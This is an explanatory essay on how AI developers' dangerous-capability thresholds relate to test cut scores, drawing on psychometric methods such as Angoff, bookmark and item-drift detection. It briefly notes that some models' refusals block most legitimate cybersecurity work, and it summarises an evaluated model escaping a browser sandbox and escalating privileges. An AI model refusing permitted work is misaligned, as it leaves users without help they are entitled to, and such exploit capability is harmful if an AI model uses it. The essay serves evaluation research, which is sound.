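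| OpenAI | High: the model gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Critical: the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks on such targets from a general goal | Critical: the model is a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
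| Google DeepMind | The model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Use of the model makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past |

Google DeepMind's biological and cyber levels refer to the harm, while OpenAI's cyber threshold describes what the model can do. Several of the thresholds depend on a baseline. OpenAI compares the help that novices get from a model with the help they would get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic has a further threshold for novel weapons. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model to do what would require one of a few hundred leading specialists in a world with no AI better than the best models of 2023.

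The thresholds for AI research are the hardest to apply. In Anthropic's example of doubling the speed of progress, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain, so a year at double speed would bring about an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). OpenAI's comparable figure is a fivefold speed-up. Lewis's objection about unequal intervals applies to both figures, because they compare rates of progress.

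Anthropic's doubling rule also depends on factors outside the model. In July 2026 the company clarified that it would not count the threshold as reached if AI tools greatly accelerated research but other factors slowed it by as much. The same model could therefore reach the threshold in a normal year but not in a year when growth in computing power was slowing.

The two cyber tiers Anthropic applied to Mythos 5.1 are not among the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report, Zvi Mowshowitz calls it odd to leave cyber risks out of the core threats. He understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough by themselves, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with them in practice. Anthropic does have safeguards against them, so a developer can take precautions against a risk even when its policy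 sets no threshold for it.

### Where the cut scores are

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI puts numerical cut scores in its framework. OpenAI comes closer, because it runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", performance levels chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. If a model stays below them, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. The group can also ask for more evidence, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies, and it bases its final judgement on all the available evidence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the framework contains almost nothing about the tests.

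Anthropic began with a stricter arrangement. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy tied each capability level to a set of safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time. In October 2024 the company stopped specifying tests in advance and instead required a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests may miss new risks or give warnings too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. In its current policy, Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will be decisive.

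This flexibility lets Anthropic replace a saturated test quickly. But someone at the company still decides which results are worrying, and without a published cut score, outsiders can't tell whether a later decision reflects a better test or a more lenient reading of the threshold.

Anthropic (2026) describes an early case of confusion between a threshold and its test in its record of changes to the policy. The first policy named placeholder tasks for testing autonomy, and Anthropic later replaced them with tasks it considered a better test. The threshold was still about tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, but one could read the policy as requiring a formal amendment even to change the test.

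### How OpenAI judged Astra

OpenAI's decision about its Astra model in August and September 2026 shows the threshold, the test and the safeguards in use. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating.

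OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses known vulnerabilities. The threshold concerns unknown flaws in well-defended systems, so the perfect score did not show whether Astra had reached it. OpenAI also worried that the benchmark had leaked into Astra's training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed vulnerabilities in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. On this version, Astra took control of the program far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also discovered two previously unknown flaws during the test and used them in an exploit.

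The most relevant evidence came from assessments led by human experts. Astra built an exploit for a hardened browser. When the browser opened an HTML file, the exploit escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. This was a reasonable judgement, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and these results covered one browser and one operating system.

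OpenAI replaced suspect items and added better evidence, but it did not change the substance of the threshold. It is harder to assess whether OpenAI's response followed the framework, which requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a partial halt. The company held back its largest training run and any work on Astra that did not meet new security controls, but continued smaller-scale training. Whether that was enough depends on when the new controls amounted to a specified standard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning.

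### How examination boards set a cut score

Examination boards have formal methods for choosing a cut score. The best known is the Angoff method, which the psychometrician William Angoff described in 1971. A panel of experts first agrees on a description of the borderline candidate, someone who only just meets the standard. Each expert then estimates the probability that this candidate would pass each test item. The sum of an expert's estimates is the score they expect the borderline candidate to get, and the cut score is the average of these sums across the panel. Panels usually discuss and revise their estimates before the final round.

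Suppose three experts judge a test of five items.

| Item | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 75% | 87% |
| 2 | 80% | 75% | 60% | 72% |
| 3 | 60% | 70% | 45% | 58% |
| 4 | 40% | 50% | 25% | 38% |
| 5 | 20% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Expected score | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

The cut score is 2.7, so a candidate has to pass three items. If the board later replaces the two easiest items with harder ones, which the panel thinks a borderline candidate would pass 35% and 25% of the time, the cut score falls to about 1.7 and candidates need only two passes. The standard is still the same, because the experts have the same borderline candidate in mind.

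IRT can place the cut score on the ability scale. Suppose the original five items all have a discrimination of 1 and have difficulties of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. A candidate with an ability (θ) of about 1.2 would then have an expected score of 2.7, so a cut score of 2.7 corresponds to a θ of about 1.2. The board can use this value for a new test on the same scale without convening another panel.

The weak point is the experts' estimates. In 1998, James Impara and Barbara Plake asked 26 teachers to estimate how their own pupils would do on the items of a science test. Although the teachers knew the pupils personally, their estimates were not very accurate for the pupils as a whole and were less accurate for the borderline ones.

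The bookmark method, which test developers introduced in the 1990s, asks less of the experts. They receive a booklet with the items in order of difficulty, from easiest to hardest, and mark the last item that a borderline candidate would still probably pass. "Probably" usually means with a probability of two thirds. The cut score is the ability at which the pass rate on the marked item is exactly two thirds, which the IRT formula puts at

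θ = b + ln(2)/a

or 0.69 above the item's difficulty when a = 1. In the example, a candidate at 1.2 would pass the item at b = 0 about 77% of the time and the item at b = 1 about 55% of the time. An accurate panel would therefore mark the item at b = 0, for a cut score of 0.69. The result is well below 1.2 because there are so few items to choose from, and a real booklet has dozens.

The two-thirds rule is a convention, and changing it changes the cut score. If the panel marks the same item but the board defines "probably" as 50%, the cut score is 0, and at 80% it is 1.39. In theory, experts asked for 80% would mark an easier item, which would offset the change, but this works only if they can reliably tell a 50% chance from an 80% chance.

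### What a borderline model would be

Both methods depend on experts who can imagine the borderline candidate. Experienced examiners have met hundreds of candidates near the pass mark, but when a developer sets a cut score for a threshold that no model has reached, nobody has seen a borderline model.

The bookmark method is also harder to apply to AI models because it requires items in order of difficulty. Experts who order the items by how hard they are for people may get the order wrong for models. Ordering them by the models' own results doesn't work for items that every model fails, as with ARC-AGI-3 at its launch. A panel could therefore be confident about the order of the easier items but have no reliable order for the hardest ones, which matter most because a dangerous capability would appear there.

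Models' uneven skills make it unclear what "borderline" means. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages of creating a weapon, from the initial idea to its release. Suppose model X succeeds 95% of the time at four of the stages and 20% of the time at the fifth, while model Y succeeds 80% of the time at every stage. Both average 80%, so they fall on the same side of any cut score set on the average. If the stages are independent and the user relies on the model for all five, X completes all of them 16% of the time (0.95⁴ × 0.2) and Y 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

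But a user who can complete the fifth stage without help needs the model for only the other four. X then succeeds 81% of the time and Y 41%. Which model is more dangerous therefore depends on who is using it, so we cannot tell which is closer to the borderline from a description of the models alone.

Examiners distinguish between compensatory standards, in which strength in one area makes up for weakness in another, and conjunctive standards, in which a candidate has to pass every part. A conjunctive standard makes sense for a surgeon but is risky for a capability threshold, because it would place a model below the threshold for being weak at one stage, even if some users could manage that stage themselves. A safer way to use the Angoff method would be to specify the user first. The panel would imagine a novice, or a well-funded team, with a model that only just enables them to succeed, and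 estimate how that model would do on each item. Each kind of user would have several such borderline models, and the cut score should be low enough to catch the one with the lowest expected score.

Once a model has reached a threshold, evaluators can rely less on imagining how such a model would score. Examiners sometimes use the contrasting groups method, in which they test people already known to be above or below the standard and look for the score that best separates the two groups. OpenAI's experts have rated Sol as High and Astra as Critical for cyberattacks, so if both models took a new cyber test, the cut score for Critical should lie somewhere between their results. Two models are a very small sample, and the method depends on the experts having rated them correctly, but a panel could at least compare its proposed cut score with real results.

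### When a threshold itself may change

The case for treating cut scores and thresholds differently rests on three premises:

1. The harm that a model causes depends on what it enables people to do, who those people are and what defences they face.
2. A capability threshold marks the level of capability at which, with those people and defences, the danger calls for stronger safeguards.
3. A test score matters to the threshold only as evidence about that capability.

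If the premises are true, a changed test can justify a new cut score but not a new threshold. New items, a different scoring rule or a leaked answer key don't make attackers more capable or targets safer. To justify a new threshold, the developer has to point to a change in the world.

This conclusion is slightly too strong, because a developer can also discover that it misjudged the threat. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, the ability to survive and spread without human help. In October 2024 the company reduced it to a checkpoint that only prompts further testing, because it had concluded that models with the capabilities it first described would not need the next level of safeguards. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel weapons to fit the actual threat better. It revised its threshold for AI research in April and July 2026, and admits that this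 threshold has been difficult to apply.

Such corrections can be legitimate, but a developer whose model is close to a threshold has a strong incentive to conclude that the threshold was wrong. Anthropic has a useful principle for its safety roadmap, which is a separate list of public goals. It tries not to lower a goal simply because it cannot meet it. For thresholds, a developer could apply both the old and the new wording to its existing models and publish any case where the verdicts differ. Outsiders could then see whether a particular model crossed the threshold under the old wording but not under the new.

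OpenAI's planned revision of its framework will test this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI considers the framework a poor fit for the systems it now builds. OpenAI announced the revision eleven days after finding that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. Its stated reasons mostly concern monitoring, alignment and security during training, so it could revise the safeguards substantially without changing the cyber threshold.

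### Better defences and better tools

Improved defences seem to be a clear example of a changed world. Suppose an attacker once needed a model with an ability of 2 to break into a typical browser and now needs one with an ability of 3, because AI has helped the browser's developers fix the easier flaws. If the AI developer's threshold names a fixed capability, such as exploiting a particular old browser, the AI developer has good reason to replace that threshold.

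But many thresholds already allow for this. Google DeepMind's cyber level refers to additional harm, and OpenAI's refers to "hardened" targets. As defences improve, a model must be more capable to cause the same harm or break into a target that still counts as hardened. The threshold's wording stays the same, but the capability needed to meet it rises from 2 to 3, so the cut score should rise too. On an old item with b = 2 and a = 1, the pass rate at the cut score rises from 50% to 73%.

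So a change in the world can also justify a new cut score while the text of the threshold stays the same. This saves the developer from amending the threshold, but it also makes a relaxation easier to miss. A developer that raises a cut score for this reason should give evidence about the defences themselves. A patch protects only the people who install it, and defences that improved because defenders had better models may fall behind again when attackers get those models.

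A model may gain new abilities without any change to its weights if its developer releases software that lets it search the web, run programs and check its own work. Since harm depends on what people can do with the whole system, the threshold should stay where it is and the developer should test the model again with the new tools. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold explicitly concerns a "tool-augmented" model. The company tests models with the best available tools, treats any single result as a lower bound on what users might achieve, and applies its framework again after a significant change in how it deploys a model.

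If evaluators keep the old test setup so that results stay comparable, they have to lower the cut score. Suppose the new tools add 0.5 to a model's ability, and the threshold corresponds to an ability of 2 with tools. Without them, it corresponds to 1.5. On an item with b = 2 and a = 1, the pass rate that signals danger then drops from 50% to 38%. An evaluator who kept the 50% mark would miss models that are dangerous once users give them the tools.

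### Added risk over existing systems

The most disputed case is a new model that is no more capable than one anyone can already download. Many people argue that such a model should be judged by its marginal risk, which is the harm that would not happen without it.

The case for this view is strong. Safeguards are worth their drawbacks only if they prevent harm, and refusing to help an attacker prevents little harm if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere. The refusals also obstruct legitimate users. Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, much of which would help defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access that let vetted security professionals use the models for some of the blocked work.

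Supporters can add that most capability thresholds already measure added risk relative to some baseline. A novice with a good library and a search engine can learn a lot of dangerous chemistry, and OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline to avoid counting what people could do without the model. If that makes sense, someone deciding what to release in 2026 might reasonably use the tools of 2026 as the baseline.

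Competition between developers provides another argument. Anthropic used to commit to keeping the absolute risk from its models acceptable regardless of what its competitors did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

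The main objection to a baseline that rises with each release is that it makes growing danger look normal. Suppose a developer strengthens its safeguards only when a model is more than one unit of ability above the best freely available model. Each new model is 0.8 units above that baseline, and a free model of equal ability appears before the next release. After five releases, ability has risen by four units and no model has triggered the rule. If the baseline had stayed fixed and the threshold had been two units above it, the third model would have triggered the rule at 2.4 units.

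A similar problem arises even without a series of releases. If two companies offer equally dangerous models at the same time, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would make little difference, since attackers would use the other. Assessors who measure each model's added risk will therefore find almost none, even though withdrawing both models might make a large difference.

Defenders of the added-risk view can reply that developers should use it only under strict conditions. OpenAI's framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. Even then, OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions would stop OpenAI from leading a race towards weaker safeguards,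 but it might still follow a rival that weakens its safeguards repeatedly. OpenAI could stay slightly more protective than the rival at every step, with each step adding too little risk to count as meaningful.

Anthropic relies more on disclosure and internal approval. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. When the argument that a model adds little risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the risk report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company. Mowshowitz welcomes Anthropic's reporting of both kinds of risk. Reporting does not reduce the danger, but it makes it harder for a developer to forget how far the baseline has moved.

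The argument from added risk is also weakest for the developers who use it most prominently, because a company with the world's most capable model cannot point to an equally capable one that is already available. Anthropic accepts a version of this. If it has a model that has reached its threshold for AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it commits to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

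Much of the dispute disappears if developers use different baselines for different decisions. A threshold with a fixed baseline tracks how dangerous models have become in total. Added risk is relevant when a developer asks how much a particular safeguard on a particular model would achieve. OpenAI's rule follows this structure by letting the company change the safeguards without claiming that the model is below the threshold. However, the fixed baseline will become harder to use, because measuring how much a model helps novices compared with the tools of 2021 requires a comparison group without newer AI, and ordinary internet searches increasingly include it.

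OpenAI has since suggested another baseline in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the limits would change as confidence in safety improves and human capabilities grow. A rival's release would not raise this baseline directly. But AI tools let people do more, so if OpenAI counts those tools as part of human capability, each new model would raise the limit for the next.

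## Item drift: when a fixed task changes its difficulty

A cut score can lose its meaning even if a developer leaves its thresholds and tests alone, because an item can become easier or harder while its text stays the same. Psychometricians call this item drift, a change over time in an item's difficulty or discrimination relative to the other items on the test.

Bock, Muraki and Pfeiffenberger (1988), in *Item Pool Maintenance in the Presence of Item Parameter Drift*, studied ten years of results from the College Board's Physics Achievement Test, which American pupils took when applying to college. The items' difficulties steadily diverged. Items became relatively easier or harder depending on their topic, which Bock and colleagues linked to changes in what secondary schools emphasised in physics. They found no evidence of drift in discrimination, which is how well an item separates stronger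 pupils from weaker ones.

If schools spend more time on electricity and less on optics, pupils who are as good at physics overall as pupils were ten years earlier will do better on electricity items and worse on optics items. An examiner who still uses the old difficulty estimates will overrate pupils on a paper with many electricity items.

### Growth, group differences and chance

Growth in ability raises pass rates on all the items but leaves the distances between their difficulties the same. Drift changes those distances.

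Item drift is a form of differential item functioning (DIF), in which equally able test takers from two groups have different chances of passing an item. In drift, the groups are test takers from different years, or older and newer models. A difference in pass rates alone does not show DIF, since one group may be more able. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, call such a difference "impact" and stress that examiners have to compare comparable test takers.

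Language models also show DIF between languages, without any passage of time. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave 102 models the same 250 maths problems in 11 languages and ranked the problems by difficulty in each language. Some problems kept almost the same rank in every language, with a standard deviation of under 3 places, while for others it was over 90. After allowing for some languages being harder overall, they traced the remaining instability to particular items. Discrimination was much less stable than difficulty. On a scale where 1 means that all languages order the items identically, agreement was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination. Translation isn't the same as time, but the result is a reason not to assume that discrimination will be as stable in AI tests as it was in the physics test.

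Chance is the other explanation to rule out. Most models give varying answers to the same question. If a model has a true pass rate of 50% on an item and attempts it ten times on Monday and ten times on Tuesday, the number of passes will differ by at least two about half the time.

### Detecting drift

The robust z statistic compares two calibrations of the same items, one on old models and one on new. Suppose each calibration sets the average ability of its group of models to 0, and the new models are one unit more able on average. Ten of the eleven shared items therefore look about one unit easier, but the last looks 2.5 units easier.

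The examiner first subtracts each item's old difficulty from its new one, which gives ten differences near −1 and one of −2.5. The median difference, −1, is the estimate of the common shift. Removing it leaves ten items near 0 and one at −1.5, so this item has drifted by 1.5 units. To judge whether that is unusual, the examiner divides by a measure of the ordinary scatter:

z = (D − median of D) / (0.74 × interquartile range of D)

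where D is an item's difference and the interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the differences. The factor 0.74 makes the result comparable to a standard deviation. If the interquartile range is 0.25, the drifting item has a z of about −8, far outside the usual limits of ±1.96. With the mean and the standard deviation instead, it would be only about −3, because the drifting item drags the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation.

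The Mantel-Haenszel procedure needs no IRT model. Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied it to differences between groups of examinees. The examiner sorts the test takers into bands by total score, then compares the groups' results on an item within each band. The groups could be, for example, 50 old and 50 new models.

| Total score | Old models | New models |
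|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 pass, 30 fail | 5 pass, 5 fail |
| High | 5 pass, 5 fail | 30 pass, 10 fail |

Overall, 30% of the old models and 70% of the new ones pass. Part of this gap comes from ability, since most new models are in the high band. But even within each band, the new models have three times the old models' odds of passing. To combine the bands, the examiner multiplies new passes by old failures in each band, divides by the number of models in the band and adds the results, which gives 5 × 30/50 + 30 × 5/50 = 6. The same calculation for new failures and old passes gives 5 × 10/50 + 10 × 5/50 = 2. The common odds ratio is therefore 6/2 = 3. If all items have a discrimination of 1, the item became ln 3 ≈ 1.1 units easier.

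Briggs's tutorial *Differential Item Functioning* explains that Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation, multiplies the logarithm of the odds ratio by −2.35 and classes any result above 1.5 or below −1.5 as large. The item in the table reaches 2.6. But with only 100 models, the usual significance test gives a p-value of about 0.06, so an examiner who required 0.05 would not flag it.

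A likelihood-ratio test can also detect a change in discrimination. The examiner fits three models to one item's results, where G is 0 for old models and 1 for new ones:

1. ln(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁θ
2. ln(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G
3. ln(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG

If the second model fits clearly better than the first, equally able old and new AI models have different chances of passing. In IRT terms, the difficulty has changed by −β₂/β₁. If the third model fits clearly better than the second, the discrimination has changed too. "Clearly better" usually means that twice the gain in log-likelihood exceeds 3.84, which happens by chance 5% of the time.

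Briggs applies this to a 31-item maths test taken by 755 female and 745 male students, using the total score in place of θ. On one item, 16% of the female students and 28% of the male students answered correctly. Adding the group improved the fit by 18.5, and adding the interaction improved it by only 0.002. The item was therefore harder for female students than for male students with the same total score, by a similar amount at every score level. This doesn't prove the item was unfair, because it may require a second skill that the test is supposed to cover.

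The choice of method for detecting drift matters a good deal. *Finding Stability* (Steedle, 2022) compared five methods on the ACT, an American college entrance test, using a 2018 form reused in 2020. On average, the ACT's own method flagged 0.4 of 19 English items, robust z flagged 2.9 and a chi-squared test flagged 7.3. With over 2,000 examinees, the chi-squared test probably picked up changes too small to matter. The two methods that removed the fewest items also produced the smallest errors in the final scores. In earlier simulations that Steedle cites, robust z flagged 8–13% of stable items, when limits of ±1.96 should flag 5%.

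### When half the items leak

All these methods need a stable basis for comparison. Robust z assumes that the median item has not drifted. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure and the likelihood-ratio test assume that the score or ability estimate used for matching is fair to both groups. A large leak can violate both assumptions.

Suppose all ten items on a test had difficulty b = 0 and discrimination a = 1 for the old models. A new model passes the first five 92% of the time and the other five 73% of the time. At least two explanations fit these results.

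| | Ability of the new model | Difficulty of the first five | Difficulty of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first five leaked | 1 | −1.5 | 0 |
| The other five became harder | 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

In both rows, θ − b is 2.5 for the first five items and 1 for the other five, so the predicted pass rates are identical. Running more attempts would give more precise estimates of those rates but no evidence for one row over the other. Other explanations also fit. For example, the model's ability could still be 0 if all ten items leaked, the first five more thoroughly. With a cut score of θ = 2, the model is well below the threshold in the first row and above it in the second.

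Robust z does not help here. If a calibration on a whole group of new models showed the same pattern, the differences would be −2.5 for five items and −1 for the other five. The median would be −1.75 and the interquartile range 1.5, so every item would have a z of about −0.7 or 0.7, and the examiner would flag none of them. If ten of eleven items leaked, the median would be −2.5 and the examiner would flag the one clean item as having become harder.

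*A Different View on DIF* (Bechger, Maris and Verstralen, 2010) gives an example from school arithmetic. Pupils at the end of primary school and the start of secondary school take the same three items. The difference in difficulty between items 2 and 3 is the same in both groups, but the difficulty of item 1 relative to them has changed. An analyst could treat items 2 and 3 as stable because they are the majority. Another option is to treat item 1, a plain subtraction, as stable because both groups should find it easy, while the other items depend on rules that secondary schools teach. Both analyses fit the data equally well, but with the same pass mark, half of the secondary pupils pass under the first and about 10% under the second.

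Each group's scale has its own arbitrary zero, so responses determine only the differences in difficulty between items within a group. An equal shift in the difficulty of every item therefore looks exactly like a change in average ability. For this reason, *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning* (Bechger and Maris, 2014) tests pairs of items for a change in their relative difficulty, without trying to identify which item changed.

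Software can hide this choice. *Investigating Drift Displacement in Rasch Item Calibrations* describes a program that centres the new difficulties on 0, so the apparent drifts must add up to 0. If many items became easier, stable items will appear to have become harder. In the ten-item example, the program would report that five items became 0.75 units easier and five became 0.75 units harder. This third explanation is no better supported than the other two.

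Most evaluators would still choose the first row, and they would usually be right, since leaks are common and few things make an old item harder. But they would be relying on knowledge of how models are trained, which doesn't come from the responses. The second row can also be true. For example, a developer may have trained the new model to refuse requests that look dangerous, and the other five items may look dangerous. Pohl, Stets and Carstensen (2017), in *Cluster-based Anchor Item Identification and Selection*, note that methods for finding stable items need an assumption of this kind, such as that most items are stable.

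An evaluator who suspects a leak needs other evidence. The developer can search the training data for the items, and the evaluator can check when each item became public or write new items of the same kind. An institute that has kept some items secret and unchanged can use them as anchor items to put old and new results on the same scale.

### Errors and real gains

*Potential Impact of Item Parameter Drift Due to Practice and Curriculum Change* (Han and Guo, 2011) lists security breaches, practice and curriculum changes as causes of drift in tests for people. AI systems have close equivalents of these causes, as well as others that are rare in human testing. Evaluators using a capability threshold need to know whether the improvement from each cause extends to the real tasks that the items represent.

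Score gains from leaked answers are mostly measurement error. A model that has memorised an exploit for a known flaw can reproduce that exploit, which is dangerous where people have not installed the patch. But its success is weak evidence that it could exploit an unpublished flaw.

Training on similar tasks is harder to classify. It resembles the change in physics teaching, which gave pupils real knowledge of some topics without making them better physicists in general. A model trained on thousands of browser exploits may be much better at attacking browsers, and a threshold about browsers should count that as a gain in capability. But if the evaluator uses browser items to represent cyberattacks in general, the same training makes the score too high. The evaluator can check how far the improvement extends by testing the model on other kinds of tasks that the developer did not train it on.

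When new tools raise a model's score, the gain is real if attackers will have those tools too. The tools still cause drift because they help more with some items than with others. A model that can run programs can easily do a long calculation but may be no better at planning an attack. If a search tool lets the model look up the solution to a test item, the higher score overstates the model's capability, because a new problem has no published solution to find.

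A better prompt doesn't change a model's weights, but it may reveal an ability that the old prompt failed to elicit. The higher score is then the better estimate of what users could achieve. But if an older model was tested only with the old prompt, the difference between the two models' scores reflects the change of prompt as well as any progress. Presentation also affects human test-takers. Bechger and colleagues compared 424 twelve-year-olds who took a 15-item test on a computer with 572 who took it on paper. Although the items looked the same, about 22% of the comparisons between pairs of items differed significantly.

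A new grading rule can change a model's score but not its capability. Even if the new rule is more accurate, any change in the score that comes from the rule alone is an error when comparing old and new scores. The new rule may also affect some items much more than others, for instance if it accepts partial solutions and only some items have them.

For the last three causes, AI evaluators have an advantage over examiners, who can't retest the pupils of 2016 as they were then. Evaluators can run an old model again, with the same weights, under the new conditions. If its score rises, the change is in the test. Rerunning an old model doesn't reveal a leak, though, because only newer models have been exposed to the leaked answers.

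### Changes between model versions

In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much scores change from one generation of a model to the next. They used 12 models, none larger than 12 billion parameters, covering three successive generations of four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). Each model answered the same 200 items from each of five benchmarks on truthfulness, fairness and safety, under three prompts.

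Scores rose or fell by an average of 8.0 percentage points, compared with about 2.2 expected from sampling noise alone. Of these changes, 47.5% were declines. On a truthfulness benchmark, Qwen's score rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%. When Fan and colleagues counted unreadable answers as wrong instead of leaving them out, the average change rose to 8.9 points, but the conclusion stayed the same.

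These results are a good reason not to assume that a model's score applies to its successor. They are not yet evidence of item drift, because a change in the total score could come from a change in ability. Fan and colleagues did not keep the results for individual items, so nobody can check whether results changed similarly across items.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) examined individual items. Two pairs of small models, Llama 3 and 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 and 3, attempted 2,000 items from the knowledge test MMLU-Pro ten times each. The small overall gains, 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen, were the net result of much larger gains and losses on individual items. For Qwen, 306 items improved and 254 got worse. More than half of all items couldn't show any change, because both versions always passed or always failed them.

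Cacioli counted a change of two passes in ten as reliable, using the same margin of error for every item. That is too lenient for items with pass rates near 50%, which often change by two passes through chance alone. Shuffling the version labels gives a better estimate of how many items would change by chance. For Qwen, 95% of the shuffles produced fewer than 299 changes in a given direction. Its actual gains only just exceeded that limit, and its losses did not. Llama's 321 gains and 270 losses both clearly exceeded its limit of 229, although they add up to 591 changed items and the paper elsewhere reports 426.

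An evaluator who saw only Llama 3.1's overall gain of 1.6 points would not know that the model had become worse at physics, where only about two items improved for every three that declined. Llama improved in economics, law and psychology, while Qwen 3 improved in physics and got worse in law. As in the College Board data, the direction of change depended on content, which suggests that differences in training changed the relative difficulty of whole subjects.

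### The effect of wording

Evaluators who worry that test items have leaked often reword them, but rewording can also make the items easier or harder. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) used one language model to rephrase 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, producing about 20 versions per problem on average, and another to check that the correct answer stayed the same. Eight open models then answered every version once.

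Microsoft's Phi-4 solved a problem about the total thickness of four books in its original wording and several others, but when the text was rewritten as a series of questions, it replied that it had too little information. On this benchmark of school maths, Phi-4 scored 93.4% with the original wording. It solved 99.2% of the problems under at least one wording and 38.2% under every wording. Across all models and benchmarks, the gap between these last two measures averaged 74.7 points.

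Phi-4's result could reflect a loss of only a few points on a typical rewording. With 20 rewordings per problem, a model that failed each of them independently 5% of the time would solve only 36% of the problems under all 20 (0.95²⁰). Thakur and colleagues also found that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, while weak models often gain more than they lose. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since a model that scores 93.4% can gain at most 6.6 points.

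Their finding that models largely agree on which rewordings lower scores the most matters more for calibration. It suggests that rewording an item often makes it harder, with a higher b for all models. If a new model does worse on the reworded version of a suspect item, the evaluator can't conclude that it had memorised the original. Older models, which could not have seen the original, should take both versions too.

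### Do falling scores after a training cutoff show a leak?

Another common check compares a model's performance on questions from before and after its training cutoff. The model cannot have trained on the later questions, so if it does worse on them, many researchers infer that earlier questions leaked. Studies of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of dated programming problems, found such a decline.

Zhang, Dev and colleagues showed in *Test of Time* (2025) that the decline depends on how the questions are written. They collected 20,277 maths and physics papers from a 26-month period and had a language model turn theorems from some of them into 1,643 multi-step problems. Eight models with cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025 did no worse on problems from papers that appeared after their cutoffs, and on average did 2.2 points better.

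Zhang and colleagues made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of papers in the same collection. On 400 papers, three models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on those from after their cutoffs. On papers from an earlier study, the drop for three other models was 3.5 to 5.3 points. The decline on LiveCodeBench also disappeared when a language model rewrote the problems without changing their solutions.

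One explanation for lower scores on rewritten questions is that models memorise wording, and a rewritten question no longer triggers the memory. If so, a drop in scores is some evidence that the model has memorised text, but the absence of a drop doesn't show that the source material was missing from the training data. For example, a model's score might not drop on a set of rewritten biology questions even though it was trained on every source paper.

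It is less clear that this would make the biology score wrong. A model that has read a paper and can use its theorem to solve a new problem has learned something, as a student would have. That knowledge is part of the danger when the threshold is about helping novices with known methods, but it distorts the score when the threshold is about discovering new ones.

Later problems may also have been slightly easier, since leaks can't explain the 2.2-point rise. In another collection, they might be slightly harder. Comparing models with different cutoffs on the same questions would control for these differences in difficulty. A question is suspicious if models that could have seen it do better than equally able models that could not, which is the definition of DIF.

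### How models differ from a population of pupils

The methods for detecting drift come from testing programmes with thousands of examinees, whereas Zhou and colleagues, for example, fitted their IRT model to 12 language models. With so few test takers, only very large drifts can be distinguished from noise. Running each model more times makes its measured pass rate more precise, but it doesn't add test takers.

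Models are also related to one another. Many share a base model or training data, or have learned from another model's outputs. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective size of a sample of n test takers who come in families of m, when results within a family have a correlation of ρ:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 100 models from five families of 20, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, the effective sample size is about 9.5. An analysis that treats all 100 models as independent will have error bars about three times too narrow and will report differences between a few families as drift.

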